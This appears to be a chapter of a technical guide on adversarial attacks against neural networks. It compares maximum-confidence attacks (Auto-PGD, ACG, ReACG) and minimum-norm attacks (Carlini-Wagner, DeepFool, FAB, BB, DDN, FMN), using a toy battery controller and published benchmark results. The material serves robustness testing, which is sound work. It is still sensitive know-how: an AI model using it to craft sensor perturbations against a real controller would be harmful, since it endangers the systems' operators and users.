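ACG starts at the centre of the permitted region, which can differ from the true observation. With ε = 0.2, a reading of 0.05 can fall only to 0 but can rise to 0.25, so ACG starts it at 0.125. This would affect a battery controller at night, when its sunlight reading is zero.

ACG has no separate momentum term, since the old direction already enters through β. It needs one gradient evaluation per step, as Auto-PGD does.

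### Which guarantees ACG gives up

ACG doesn't meet the conditions under which conjugate gradients are guaranteed to reach an optimum within n steps. It moves along sign(s) rather than s, which discards the relative sizes of the entries of s. The projection then shortens or cancels part of the move. If the loss is quadratic, the coefficient formula still makes each new direction conjugate to the last movement, but ACG doesn't follow that direction exactly, so conjugacy doesn't build up from step to step.

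ACG also doesn't search for the best point along each direction, because every trial point would need another forward pass. A step can therefore overshoot and lower the loss. Unlike a quadratic function, a network's loss has curvature that varies from place to place and can have many local maxima, so even an exact conjugate gradient method could stop at one that isn't the highest.

Convergence proofs for non-quadratic functions often assume that β is never negative, and some implementations replace negative values with zero. ACG keeps negative values, so moving in the new direction can lower the loss, even with a very small step.

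Only a rule for choosing directions remains. The attack keeps the perturbation within the budget and returns the best one it has visited, but that one is not guaranteed to be close to the worst case.

### Both attacks on the two-reading controller

With the negative margin as the loss, a budget of 0.2 and a first step of 0.4, the two attacks take these paths from the true observation:

| Step | Auto-PGD | Margin | ACG | Margin |
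|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | 0.30 | (0, 0) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.32 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.32 |
| 2 | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.395 | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.12 |
| 3 | (0.075, 0.075) | 0.23 | | |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.01 | | |
| 5 | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.12 | | |

Auto-PGD and ACG both move first to the corner where FGSM failed. The gradient there is (−0.6, −1.1), which moved ordinary PGD to the opposite corner.

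ACG combines this gradient with the previous one. The first gradient was (1, 0.5), so the change y is (1.6, 1.6), and

β = (0.6 × 1.6 + 1.1 × 1.6) / (1 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 2.72 / 2.4 = 17/15.

The new direction is (−0.6, −1.1) + 17/15 × (1, 0.5), or about (0.53, −0.53), so ACG raises the first reading and lowers the second. The projection keeps the first at 0.2, and the attack reaches the lowest margin within the budget on its second step.

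Auto-PGD takes longer, but momentum stops it from repeating PGD's cycle. Each reversal falls short of the opposite corner, and by step 3 the attack is near the middle, where the two gradient entries have different signs. It changes the action on step 4 and reaches the best corner on step 5.

Even without momentum, the checkpoints would have broken the cycle, but much later. In a 100-step run, the attack would return to the start at each of the first two checkpoints, halving its step size to 0.2 and then to 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, it would change the action soon after step 41.

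ACG leaves the best corner after finding it. Its next coefficient is −4.875, which gives the direction (0, 1.5) and moves the iterate back to (0.2, 0.2). The attack keeps the right answer only because it saved that corner. If negative coefficients had been replaced by zero, ACG would have stayed there.

This example shows how the attacks work, but it is not evidence that ACG is generally better. PGD with a step of 0.1 changed the action on its third step, sooner than Auto-PGD. From the start (−0.1, 0.15), all three attacks end in the corner (−0.2, 0.2), although ACG leaves it once for (−0.2, −0.2) before returning. All three need another start to find the failure.

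### ACG against Auto-PGD on 64 image classifiers

Yamamura and colleagues compared the two attacks on 64 classifiers trained to resist attack, using the margin loss, 100 steps per start and five starts. ACG had the higher success rate on 63 of them. The table shows its lead in percentage points:

| Image collection | Classifiers | Smallest lead | Median lead | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
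| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 6.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17 | −0.21 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The result is very consistent, but the gains are small. On CIFAR-100, ACG led by more than one percentage point on only one classifier and lost on another. When both attacks used the difference-of-logits ratio instead, ACG was ahead on every classifier, including the one where it had lost.

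ACG's lead of 6.10 points is an outlier. It comes from a small CIFAR-10 network, on which ACG had a success rate of 55.77% and Auto-PGD 49.67%. These rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Yamamura and colleagues also used this network for their timing test and much of their analysis, so those results come from the case most favorable to ACG.

ACG's more useful advantage may be that it needs fewer restarts. With one start, it matched or beat five starts of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the 64 classifiers. The two attacks take almost the same time per step. On the outlier network, five starts took 21 minutes 16 seconds with ACG and 22 minutes 6 seconds with Auto-PGD. One start of ACG took just under 7 minutes and succeeded on 53.40% of images, more than Auto-PGD did with five starts. The single ACG start uses no randomness, so another tester can repeat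 it exactly.

ACG's advantage nearly disappears when it runs alongside other attacks. Yamamura and colleagues replaced one of AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD with ACG and reran the set on eight classifiers. The new set did better on four, the same on two and worse on two. The largest difference was 0.32 percentage points, and the others were at most 0.04. Evidently, other attacks in the set also find most of the extra failures that ACG finds.

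### The diversity index and the explanation for the gain

Yamamura and colleagues argue that ACG succeeds more often because its search is more varied. They measure this with a diversity index, computed from the last ten perturbations of a run. For a distance θ, they link every pair of perturbations that lie within θ of each other in the l2 norm. The clustering coefficient C(θ) is the share of each point's neighbours that are also linked to one another, averaged over the points. The index is then

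DI = (1/M) ∫₀ᴹ (1 − C(θ)) dθ,

where M is the l2 width of the permitted region. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the points form tight groups.

Suppose three points are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, in a region 4 units wide. For θ between 1 and 2, the middle point is linked to both ends, but the ends are not linked to each other. C is 2/3 over that range and 1 elsewhere (a point with fewer than two neighbours counts as fully clustered), so the index is 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.083. If the points are at 0, 0.1 and 2 instead, this pattern occurs only for θ between 1.9 and 2, and the index is about 0.008.

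ACG had a higher index than Auto-PGD, especially while its steps were large. It also moved further at each step, and the projection undid less of its movement. Auto-PGD tends to step repeatedly past the edge of the permitted region, and the projection returns it to almost the same place.

The index takes no account of the loss, so a high value can't show that a search is a good one. Random guessing would score well too. The better evidence comes from an experiment on the outlier network, in which Yamamura and colleagues switched between gradient and conjugate directions partway through the attack:

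| Directions used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient throughout (Auto-PGD) | 49.67% |
| Gradient for steps of 2ε, then conjugate | 50.85% |
| Conjugate for steps of 2ε, then gradient | 55.77% |
| Conjugate throughout (ACG) | 55.77% |

On this network, the whole gain came from the period before the first halving of the step size.

Negative coefficients are essential to ACG. Yamamura and colleagues replaced them with zero, which affected 30% to 41% of the steps on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack was then slightly weaker than Auto-PGD on two of the classifiers and only one point better on the third, the outlier. This fits the two-reading example, where a negative coefficient moved ACG out of a corner where the gradient would have kept it.

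Under the margin loss, each attack targets the highest-scoring label other than the original one. This target changed at least once on 42.47% of images under ACG, but on only 1.36% under Auto-PGD. The two attacks ended with different targets on 96% of the images where ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed.

This part of the explanation requires several rivals. A controller that only chooses between charging and discharging has one, so ACG could not gain by switching between rivals. It could gain if the controller chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. None of the 64 networks was a controller.

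### ReACG and tests by another group

The coefficient β can become very large. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found that its average absolute value over 10,000 images was below 10 in some steps and around 500 in others. When |β| is around 500, the old direction far outweighs the new gradient. If β is also positive, the attack repeats its last move, often into the edge of the permitted region.

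Their revised attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), checks for this at every step. It divides each entry of the new gradient by the matching entry of the old direction and averages the absolute values of the ratios. If |β| is larger than that average, ReACG recomputes β from gradients scaled to length 1 and uses the new value if its absolute value is smaller. On the second step of the two-reading example, the average is 1.4, which is larger than |β| = 17/15, so ReACG keeps β and takes the same step as ACG.

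ReACG also takes large steps for longer. An automated search on five CIFAR-10 classifiers led to new checkpoints at steps 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94 of a 100-step run.

The ReACG paper's formula for β has a minus sign that the ACG paper's formula lacks, so it is worth checking when coding the attack from the ReACG paper. The ACG version is the one that follows from the classical method. With the extra minus sign, β in the example becomes −17/15, and the attack goes to (−0.2, −0.2), as PGD does.

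The ReACG paper compares ReACG, ACG and Auto-PGD on 30 classifiers, running each attack for 100 steps from a single start. With the margin loss, ReACG beat ACG on 27 classifiers, Auto-PGD on 27, and both on 25. It was the strongest on all ten ImageNet classifiers. But its lead over ACG was at most 0.34 percentage points, and ACG overtook it in runs of 400 steps or more on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

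In the same test, ACG with the margin loss did worse than Auto-PGD on three classifiers, by up to 0.94 points, and all three were blends of two networks. Yamamura and colleagues found that, on these blends, ReACG still succeeded on some images where Auto-PGD failed, so they suggest running both attacks.

Xie and colleagues, a separate group, got less favourable results for ACG. They ran it for 100 steps on seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, but the results for one duplicate another's, probably by mistake. On the other six, their PMA attack left accuracy 0.91 to 0.98 points lower than ACG did. ACG also left accuracy 0.04 to 0.11 points higher than their run of Auto-PGD with the margin loss.

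In the ReACG paper, which covers the same six classifiers, ACG beat Auto-PGD on five, by 0.17 to 0.32 points. On those five, the two groups' estimates of ACG's advantage over Auto-PGD differ by only 25 to 36 images in every 10,000, but that is enough to reverse the order of the attacks. Xie and colleagues don't say which loss they used for ACG, and a difference in loss might explain the disagreement.

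## Finding the smallest change: penalty, boundary and shrinking-bound methods

FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and ACG all need a budget before they start. A minimum-norm attack instead has to balance two aims, keeping the perturbation small and pushing the margin below zero. Penalty methods add the aims together and minimise the sum. Boundary methods find the surface where the action changes and move along it towards the original observation. Shrinking-bound methods run a maximum-confidence attack and keep adjusting its budget. (Pintor and colleagues call the three designs soft-constraint, boundary and projected-gradient attacks.)

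### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

The best-known penalty method comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its untargeted l2 form, the attack tries to

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ),

where m is the margin, c is a positive constant that sets the weight of the margin, and κ is how far below zero the attack should push it. With κ = 0, the second term disappears once the action changes, and from then on only the size of the perturbation counts. A larger κ produces a larger perturbation whose effect is harder to undo. Carlini and Wagner used this to attack one network with perturbations computed on another. At κ = 40, practically every perturbation computed on an ordinary digit classifier also fooled a defended one.

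The linear version of the two-reading controller, m = 0.3 − a − 0.5b, shows what c does. While the margin is positive, the sum is lowest at a = c/2 and b = c/4:

| c | Perturbation with the lowest sum | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.05, 0.025) | 0.2375 |
| 0.4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| 0.48 | (0.24, 0.12) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.24, 0.12) | 0 |

If c is below 0.48, the action stays the same. Any larger c leads to (0.24, 0.12), the smallest l2 change. On a real network, though, a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent lower the margin while barely limiting the perturbation's size, so the search can end with a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. On handwritten digits, 70% of the perturbations found this way were within 5% of the best one found with any c, and 98% were within 30%.

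### Why the search for the constant is slow

For a linear margin, the smallest constant that works is

c = 2m / ‖∇m‖₂²,

with m and its gradient taken at the original observation. Every observation therefore needs its own constant. The constant also depends on the scale of the scores. If a controller's scores are 100 times larger, c has to be 100 times smaller.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) collected the constants that the attack selected for handwritten digits. The constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000, and were often larger for networks trained to resist attack.

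The attack finds c by bisection, and each trial value requires a complete run of gradient descent. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient evaluations per image. They say that 1,000 steps would usually have come close to the optimum.

Their comparison also shows why the penalty uses scores instead of probabilities. They tested seven losses on digit images, with a random wrong label as the target. The margin between scores always succeeded, with an average l2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded but needed an average change of 4.35, and the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. For one of the weaker losses, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one, so a constant large enough to start the search was hundreds of thousands of times too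 large by the end.

### Range limits and other norms

Carlini and Wagner keep each perturbed reading between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. This is awkward for sensors that can read exactly 0, such as a sunlight sensor at night, because 0 corresponds to w = −∞, where the curve is flat and the gradient vanishes. The paper widens the range slightly to avoid dividing by zero, but a reading near either end still responds very little to w. With the best loss, clipping the readings after each step did just as well (an average perturbation size of 3.41), so a tester can use clipping instead.

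The l∞ norm needs a different penalty, because ‖δ‖∞ depends only on the largest entry. Gradient descent shrinks that entry while another grows, then shrinks the second while the first grows back. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every entry above a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 each time all entries are below it.

The l0 attack runs the l2 attack repeatedly. After each successful run, it finds the input that contributes least to the result and fixes it at its original value, stopping when the l2 attack fails. On a controller, this would leave a short list of sensors whose readings an attacker could alter to change the action, though not necessarily the shortest such list.

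Carlini and Wagner's attack became famous for defeating defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the scores roughly 100 times larger, so the gradients of the usual losses rounded to zero. Their attack succeeded on every image under all three norms.

Their l∞ results on undefended networks were less impressive. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target label for each image, their average perturbation size was 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for iterated FGSM with a search over budgets.

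### DeepFool's repeated linearisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoid the constant altogether. Their attack treats the margin as a straight line, jumps to the point where that line reaches zero, and repeats from there until the action changes. Under l2, each step is

δ ← δ − m ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂²,

with m and its gradient taken at the current point. With two actions, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The iterates can converge to the boundary without crossing it, so the attack multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02.

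With more than two actions, DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary for each other action and steps towards the nearest one, which may not be that of the action with the second-highest score. Suppose "do nothing" scores 0.3 below the chosen action and "discharge 10%" scores 1.7 below. If the gradients of these gaps have l2 norms of 0.5 and 5, the estimated distances are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 1.7/5 = 0.34, so DeepFool steps towards the boundary for "discharge 10%".

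On the two-reading controller with its 8ab term, the l2 version succeeds in two steps:

| Step | Perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.24, 0.12) | 0.23 |
| 2 | (0.245, −0.042) | −0.006 |

The result has an l2 size of 0.248, while the smallest possible is about 0.218.

Under l∞, it does much worse on this controller. The first step leads to (0.2, 0.2), the corner where FGSM failed. As long as both gradient entries have the same sign, each step changes both readings by the same amount, and no perturbation with a = b changes the action. The attack jumps back and forth along that line for 11 steps before it reaches a point where the signs differ. The twelfth step goes to (0.60, −0.35). Clipping the first reading to its range leaves a perturbation of size 0.5, three times the size needed.

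Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. Its perturbations were still, on average, about five times smaller than FGSM's on small networks and more than ten times smaller on two ImageNet networks.

DeepFool seems to be good enough for some networks but not others. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, Rony and colleagues found that its perturbations had the lowest median size of the attacks they compared, although it failed on 1.5% of images. On a digit classifier trained to resist attack, its average perturbation size was 4.96, compared with 1.84 for their own attack.

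### Fast Adaptive Boundary: pulling the result back

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) adds the pull towards the original observation that DeepFool lacks. As described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, each iteration works as follows:

1. Linearise the margin at the current point, for the rival with the nearest estimated boundary. The points where this straight-line margin is zero form a flat surface.
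2. Find the point on that surface nearest to the current point, and the point on it nearest to the original observation. Both must respect the range of every reading.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far (by a factor of 1.05) to help cross the true boundary. The original observation's share is at most 10% in the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments.
4. If the action has changed, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, then shrink it by 10% and continue from there.

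After the last iteration, three more forward passes refine the best perturbation by searching along the line between it and the original observation.

For example, FAB can start where DeepFool stopped under l2, at (0.245, −0.042). Shrinking this change by 10% gives (0.220, −0.038), where the margin is 0.032. The next iteration moves to (0.227, −0.059), which changes the action with an l2 size of 0.234 and removes almost half of DeepFool's excess over the smallest change.

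FAB has no step size, and multiplying a network's scores by a constant doesn't affect the attack, because FAB estimates distance by dividing the margin by the margin's gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a larger step size to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without any adjustment. This makes FAB attractive for controllers trained by Q-learning, whose scores can be very large.

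FAB and PGD were each run with 100 restarts on six classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over five budgets per classifier, FAB reduced accuracy to 45.5% and PGD to 46.1% for l∞, compared with 35.6% and 44.9% for l2, and 29.5% and 49.5% for l1. Part of the l1 and l2 gap comes from one of the digit classifiers, on which PGD fails badly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was the stronger attack by about one percentage point under l∞ and 1.5 under l2.

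FAB's main drawback is needing the gradient of every action's score at each iteration. A second version considers only one rival action at a time, so the work per iteration does not depend on the number of actions.

### Starting from an input that already changes the output

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), usually called Brendel and Bethge or BB, approaches the boundary from the other side. It starts from an input that already produces a different output, however far away that input is. In the paper's experiments, the starting input was the nearest image with a different label. For a controller, it can come from any log of past observations that includes an hour with a different action.

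Up to ten steps of bisection between the start and the original observation find a point near the boundary. From there, each step solves a small optimisation problem. It picks the move s that brings the perturbation closest to zero in the chosen norm, subject to three conditions:

- The straight-line estimate of the margin after the move is zero, so m + ∇m · s = 0.
- Every reading stays in its range.
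- The move stays inside a trust region, meaning that its l2 length is below a set limit.

The paper prints the first condition as ∇m · s = m, which would move the point away from the boundary. The method needs the trust region because the linear estimate is reliable only near the current point.

Suppose that the log for the two-reading controller contains an observation that differs by (0.5, 0), where the margin is −0.2. Bisection leads to (0.3, 0). With moves of at most 0.1, the l∞ version continues:

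| Step | Perturbation | l∞ size | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| after bisection | (0.3, 0) | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.212, −0.047) | 0.212 | 0.033 |
| 2 | (0.161, −0.133) | 0.161 | 0.035 |
| 3 | (0.165, −0.165) | 0.165 | −0.001 |

The boundary curves, so the first two steps end slightly on the wrong side of it. The third step finds the smallest l∞ change to three decimal places. DeepFool had trouble under l∞ because it started at the original observation, where the gradient points the wrong way for the second reading. BB avoids this problem because it never uses that gradient.

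Starting far away also helps against defences that spoil the gradient around the original input. On Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, the median l2 size of the change was 1.15 with BB and 3.24 with Carlini and Wagner's attack. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, the two sizes were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.75. Brendel and colleagues found that making the trust region 100 times too large or too small worsened the results by less than 15%.

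BB needs a valid starting point. Cinà and colleagues ran one library's version on CIFAR-10 with its default settings, and it succeeded on only 38% to 43% of images. An attack that starts from a successful adversarial example should never fail, so the likely cause is the search for a starting point. They also found that the original code crashes if any input in a batch lacks a starting point. A tester should therefore supply the starting observations.

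### Shrinking the bound one step at a time

A maximum-confidence attack can also find the smallest change if the tester runs it at a series of bounds. On the two-reading controller, the linear estimate suggests a first l∞ bound of 0.2, and bisection continues from there:

| Bound | Lowest margin within it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | changed |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | original |
| 0.15 | 0.045 | original |
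| 0.175 | −0.0325 | changed |

The smallest change must lie between 0.15 and 0.175, and its true size is 0.165. A single fixed-budget attack at 0.2 would have returned (0.2, −0.2), which is 21% larger than necessary.

Each row of that table costs a complete attack. The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), by Rony and colleagues, instead changes the bound after every gradient step. It works only under l2, and each step goes as follows:

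1. Move the perturbation a distance α along the gradient of cross-entropy.
2. If the previous perturbation changed the output, multiply the bound ε by 0.95. Otherwise, multiply it by 1.05.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its l2 size is exactly ε, then clip every input to its range.

The gradient sets only the direction of the perturbation, and the success or failure of the last step sets its size, ε, so no constant is needed to balance the two. Near the boundary, ε alternately shrinks and grows by 5%. Since 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, each pair of steps lowers ε by 0.25%, which gradually refines the result.

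The saving over Carlini and Wagner's attack is very large:

| Image collection | Gradient evaluations, Carlini and Wagner | Average l2 size | Average size, DDN with 100 evaluations | Average size, DDN with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 54,007 | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

On digits, DDN came within 5% of the penalty method with about one five-hundredth of the gradient evaluations. On the other two collections, it found smaller perturbations as well. With 1,000 ImageNet images, the difference was ten minutes against more than 35 hours. (DDN with 100 evaluations failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images, and the averages leave failures out.)

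### Fast Minimum-Norm: the two alternating steps

Pintor and colleagues extended this idea to the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms in their Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack. FMN starts at the original observation with the bound ε set to 0, then alternates between updating ε and updating the perturbation.

The ε-step sets the new bound according to what has happened so far:

- If no perturbation has changed the action yet, ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m / ‖∇m‖_q. This is the current size plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, with q denoting the dual norm.
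- If an earlier perturbation changed the action but the current one doesn't, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current perturbation changes the action, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ. It must also be no larger than the smallest successful perturbation so far.

The δ-step then lowers the margin within the new bound:

δ ← clip(P(δ − α ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂)),

where P projects the perturbation to size ε in the chosen norm if it is larger, and clip returns every reading to its range. This is one step of projected gradient descent on the margin, so the inner step of this minimum-norm attack is a maximum-confidence step. It differs from the usual l∞ version of PGD in following the gradient itself, scaled to l2 length 1, instead of its sign.

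Both α and γ shrink during the run along a cosine curve:

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where K is the total number of steps. Pintor and colleagues start γ at 0.05 or 0.3 and end it at 0.0001. Without this decay, the bound would keep swinging across the boundary by the same proportion.

FMN also lets the perturbation be smaller than the bound. DDN always scales it to the full size of the bound, which causes problems under norms such as l0 and l1, where a good perturbation changes only a few inputs. FMN also uses the margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

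With α fixed at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the l∞ version takes this path on the two-reading controller:

| Step | Bound ε | Perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | (0.089, 0.045) | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.346 | (0.184, 0.013) | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.253 | (0.252, −0.061) | −0.044 |
| 4 | 0.240 | (0.240, −0.132) | −0.128 |
| 5 | 0.228 | (0.228, −0.189) | −0.179 |
| 11 | 0.168 | (0.168, −0.168) | −0.009 |
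| 12 | 0.159 | (0.159, −0.159) | 0.017 |

The first bound is again 0.2, but one small step does not reach it, so the attack estimates the bound again. It first succeeds at step 3. The bound then shrinks by 5% per step until it is too small at step 12. The best perturbation so far has a size of 0.168, and a decaying γ would bring it closer to 0.165.

The margin falls to −0.179 at step 5, even though the attack is meant to find the smallest change, because the bound is still too large and the inner step uses all of it.

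### How FMN compared with the other attacks

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four classifiers for digits and three for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images from each dataset. All but one of the networks were trained in some way to resist attacks. They compared FMN with Carlini and Wagner's attack and DDN under l2, FAB under l1, l2 and l∞, and BB under all four norms. They gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes.

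They tuned each attack in two ways, either choosing the best settings for every image separately or using the same settings for all images. Individual tuning means running each attack 10 to 16 times per image, so the second set of results is closer to ordinary use. The table gives the median l∞ sizes with shared settings:

| Network | FAB | BB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, undefended | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.140 |
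| Digits, trained against l∞ attacks | 0.365 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| Digits, trained against l2 attacks | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Digits, trained with interval bounds | 0.900 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks with extra data | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 attacks | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

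Under l∞, FMN found the smallest perturbations on six of the seven networks, though its margin on one was only 0.001. With individual tuning, the differences between FMN and BB shrink to at most 0.009, so FMN's advantage is mostly that it needs less tuning.

Tuning matters even more under l1. On the digit classifier trained against l∞ attacks, FAB's median perturbation size rose from 3.08 with individual settings to 225.7 with shared ones, while FMN's rose only from 2.95 to 4.18.

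Under l2, FMN has little advantage over DDN. With shared settings, each had the smaller median perturbation on three of the seven networks, and they tied on the other. DDN's largest advantage was on the digit classifier trained with interval bounds, where its median was 1.15 and FMN's was 1.56. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on such networks.

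They also counted how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 queries. Under l∞, FMN needed 5 to 22 queries, depending on the network, BB 5 to 24 and FAB 11 to 54. Under l2, FMN needed 7 to 190, DDN 4 to 474 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 33 to 799, though the last gave no result on one network. An attack can do well on this measure by settling quickly on a needlessly large perturbation, so the counts are only meaningful alongside the perturbation sizes.

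FMN's steps are also faster than those of the boundary methods. On the first CIFAR-10 network in the table, an l∞ query took 25 milliseconds with FMN, 61 with BB and 85 with FAB.

### Using these attacks on short lists of sensor readings

These algorithms need only a list of numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit, so the input doesn't have to be an image. However, their published settings come from work on images, and some of those settings are unsuitable for a controller with 31 readings.

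FMN's step size is the most important setting to change. If the gradient entries are all about the same size, a step of length α moves each of d readings by about α/√d. Pintor and colleagues start α at 10 or more under l∞, and a step of 10 moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.18. With 31 readings, the same step would move each one by about 1.8, far more than its whole range. Setting α to 1 brings the move back to about 0.18. On the two-reading controller, a step size of 10 makes FMN jump between opposite corners of the permitted range until α has decayed far enough.

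DDN's settings are designed for 8-bit images. Rony and colleagues round every input to one of 256 levels at each step, and a tester should turn this rounding off for sensor readings. They also chose the 5% change in the bound so that 100 steps, starting from 1, could reach the smallest change an 8-bit image allows. The smallest successful change to a controller's input may be smaller than that, and the attack would then need more steps or a smaller starting bound.

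The boundary methods are easier to use with fewer inputs. Brendel and colleagues wrote their own solver for BB because general-purpose ones were too slow and unstable on images. With 31 readings, a general-purpose solver should handle the l1, l2 and l∞ versions. FAB's projection accepts separate limits for each reading, so a tester can hold the time of day fixed. The computation FAB needs grows with the number of actions, which matters more for a controller with 20 charging levels than for one with three.

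Even Carlini and Wagner's attack is practical on a network this small if the tester has only a few observations. For a whole year of hourly decisions, it would take 1.75 billion gradient evaluations at 200,000 per decision, compared with 8.8 million for FMN at 1,000 steps.

To find out how few sensors an attacker would have to control, a tester can use the l0 version of FMN or the more recent σ-zero, which ranked first among l0 attacks in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark. A more thorough option, though impractical on images, is to attack each of the 31 readings and each of the 465 pairs separately, holding all the other readings fixed.

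## Counting the cost of an attack

Most of the comparisons so far have been based on the number of steps. That is fair between two versions of PGD, but a step of one attack can take several times as much computation as a step of another. Passes through the network are a better unit, with each gradient evaluation made up of one forward and one backward pass.

### Why steps are a poor unit

A PGD step takes one backward pass, while a step of the full version of FAB takes 20 on a controller with 20 charging levels. Cinà and colleagues also found implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack that use extra backward passes because they compute the gradients of two scores separately, although one pass on the difference between the scores would be enough. With a limit of 2,000 passes per image, one version of FAB used an average of 363 forward and 1,629 backward passes on an undefended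 CIFAR-10 classifier.

Restarts multiply the computation an attack needs, and so do inner searches, such as the search for the constant in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Early stopping reduces the computation. With Doldo and colleagues' early-stopping method, PGD runs limited to 1,000 steps averaged 26, 30 and 376 steps on three CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The number of passes an attack needs can therefore depend on how robust the network is. AutoAttack runs its later attacks only on images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. On 13 classifiers under l∞, Scionis and colleagues measured averages from 192 to 6,691 passes per image. Their figures fit about 200 passes for every image, plus roughly 9,600 more for each image that is still classified correctly after all the attacks.

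With no early stopping, the nominal costs are:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per observation |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| PGD with k steps | k |
| ACG, five starts of 100 steps | 500 |
| Typical minimum-norm run | about 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps at each of ten budgets | 1,000 |

(A final forward pass to check the last perturbation adds slightly to some of these.)

### How AttackBench compares the two families

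AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to 2,000 passes per input, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. The targets are five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers.

A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code can finish without improving its result. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation the attack has tried. Some libraries return only the last one, so a tester who calls them directly may get worse results than those in the benchmark.

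The doubling and bisection search described earlier finds the distances for fixed-budget attacks. It tries ten budgets, starting from 1/255 under l∞, and all ten share the 2,000 passes. An attack with one forward and one backward pass per step therefore gets about 100 steps at each budget, while a minimum-norm attack can use 1,000 steps in a single run.

The benchmark then scores each attack by the area under its robustness curve:

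score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*).

Here A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the best curve, which uses the smallest perturbations that any attack found. Both areas are measured up to ε₀, the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. ρ₀ is the classifier's accuracy without attack, which would be 1 for a controller. An attack that always matches the best known perturbation scores 1, usually written as 100, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

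The five distances used earlier can serve as the best known results:

| Observation | Smallest known change | Change found by another attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | none |

The best curve reaches zero at ε₀ = 0.30, and the area under it is the average distance, 0.123. The other attack's failure counts as a distance of 0.30, which gives an area of 0.136. That attack's score is (0.30 − 0.136) / (0.30 − 0.123), or 92.7 out of 100.

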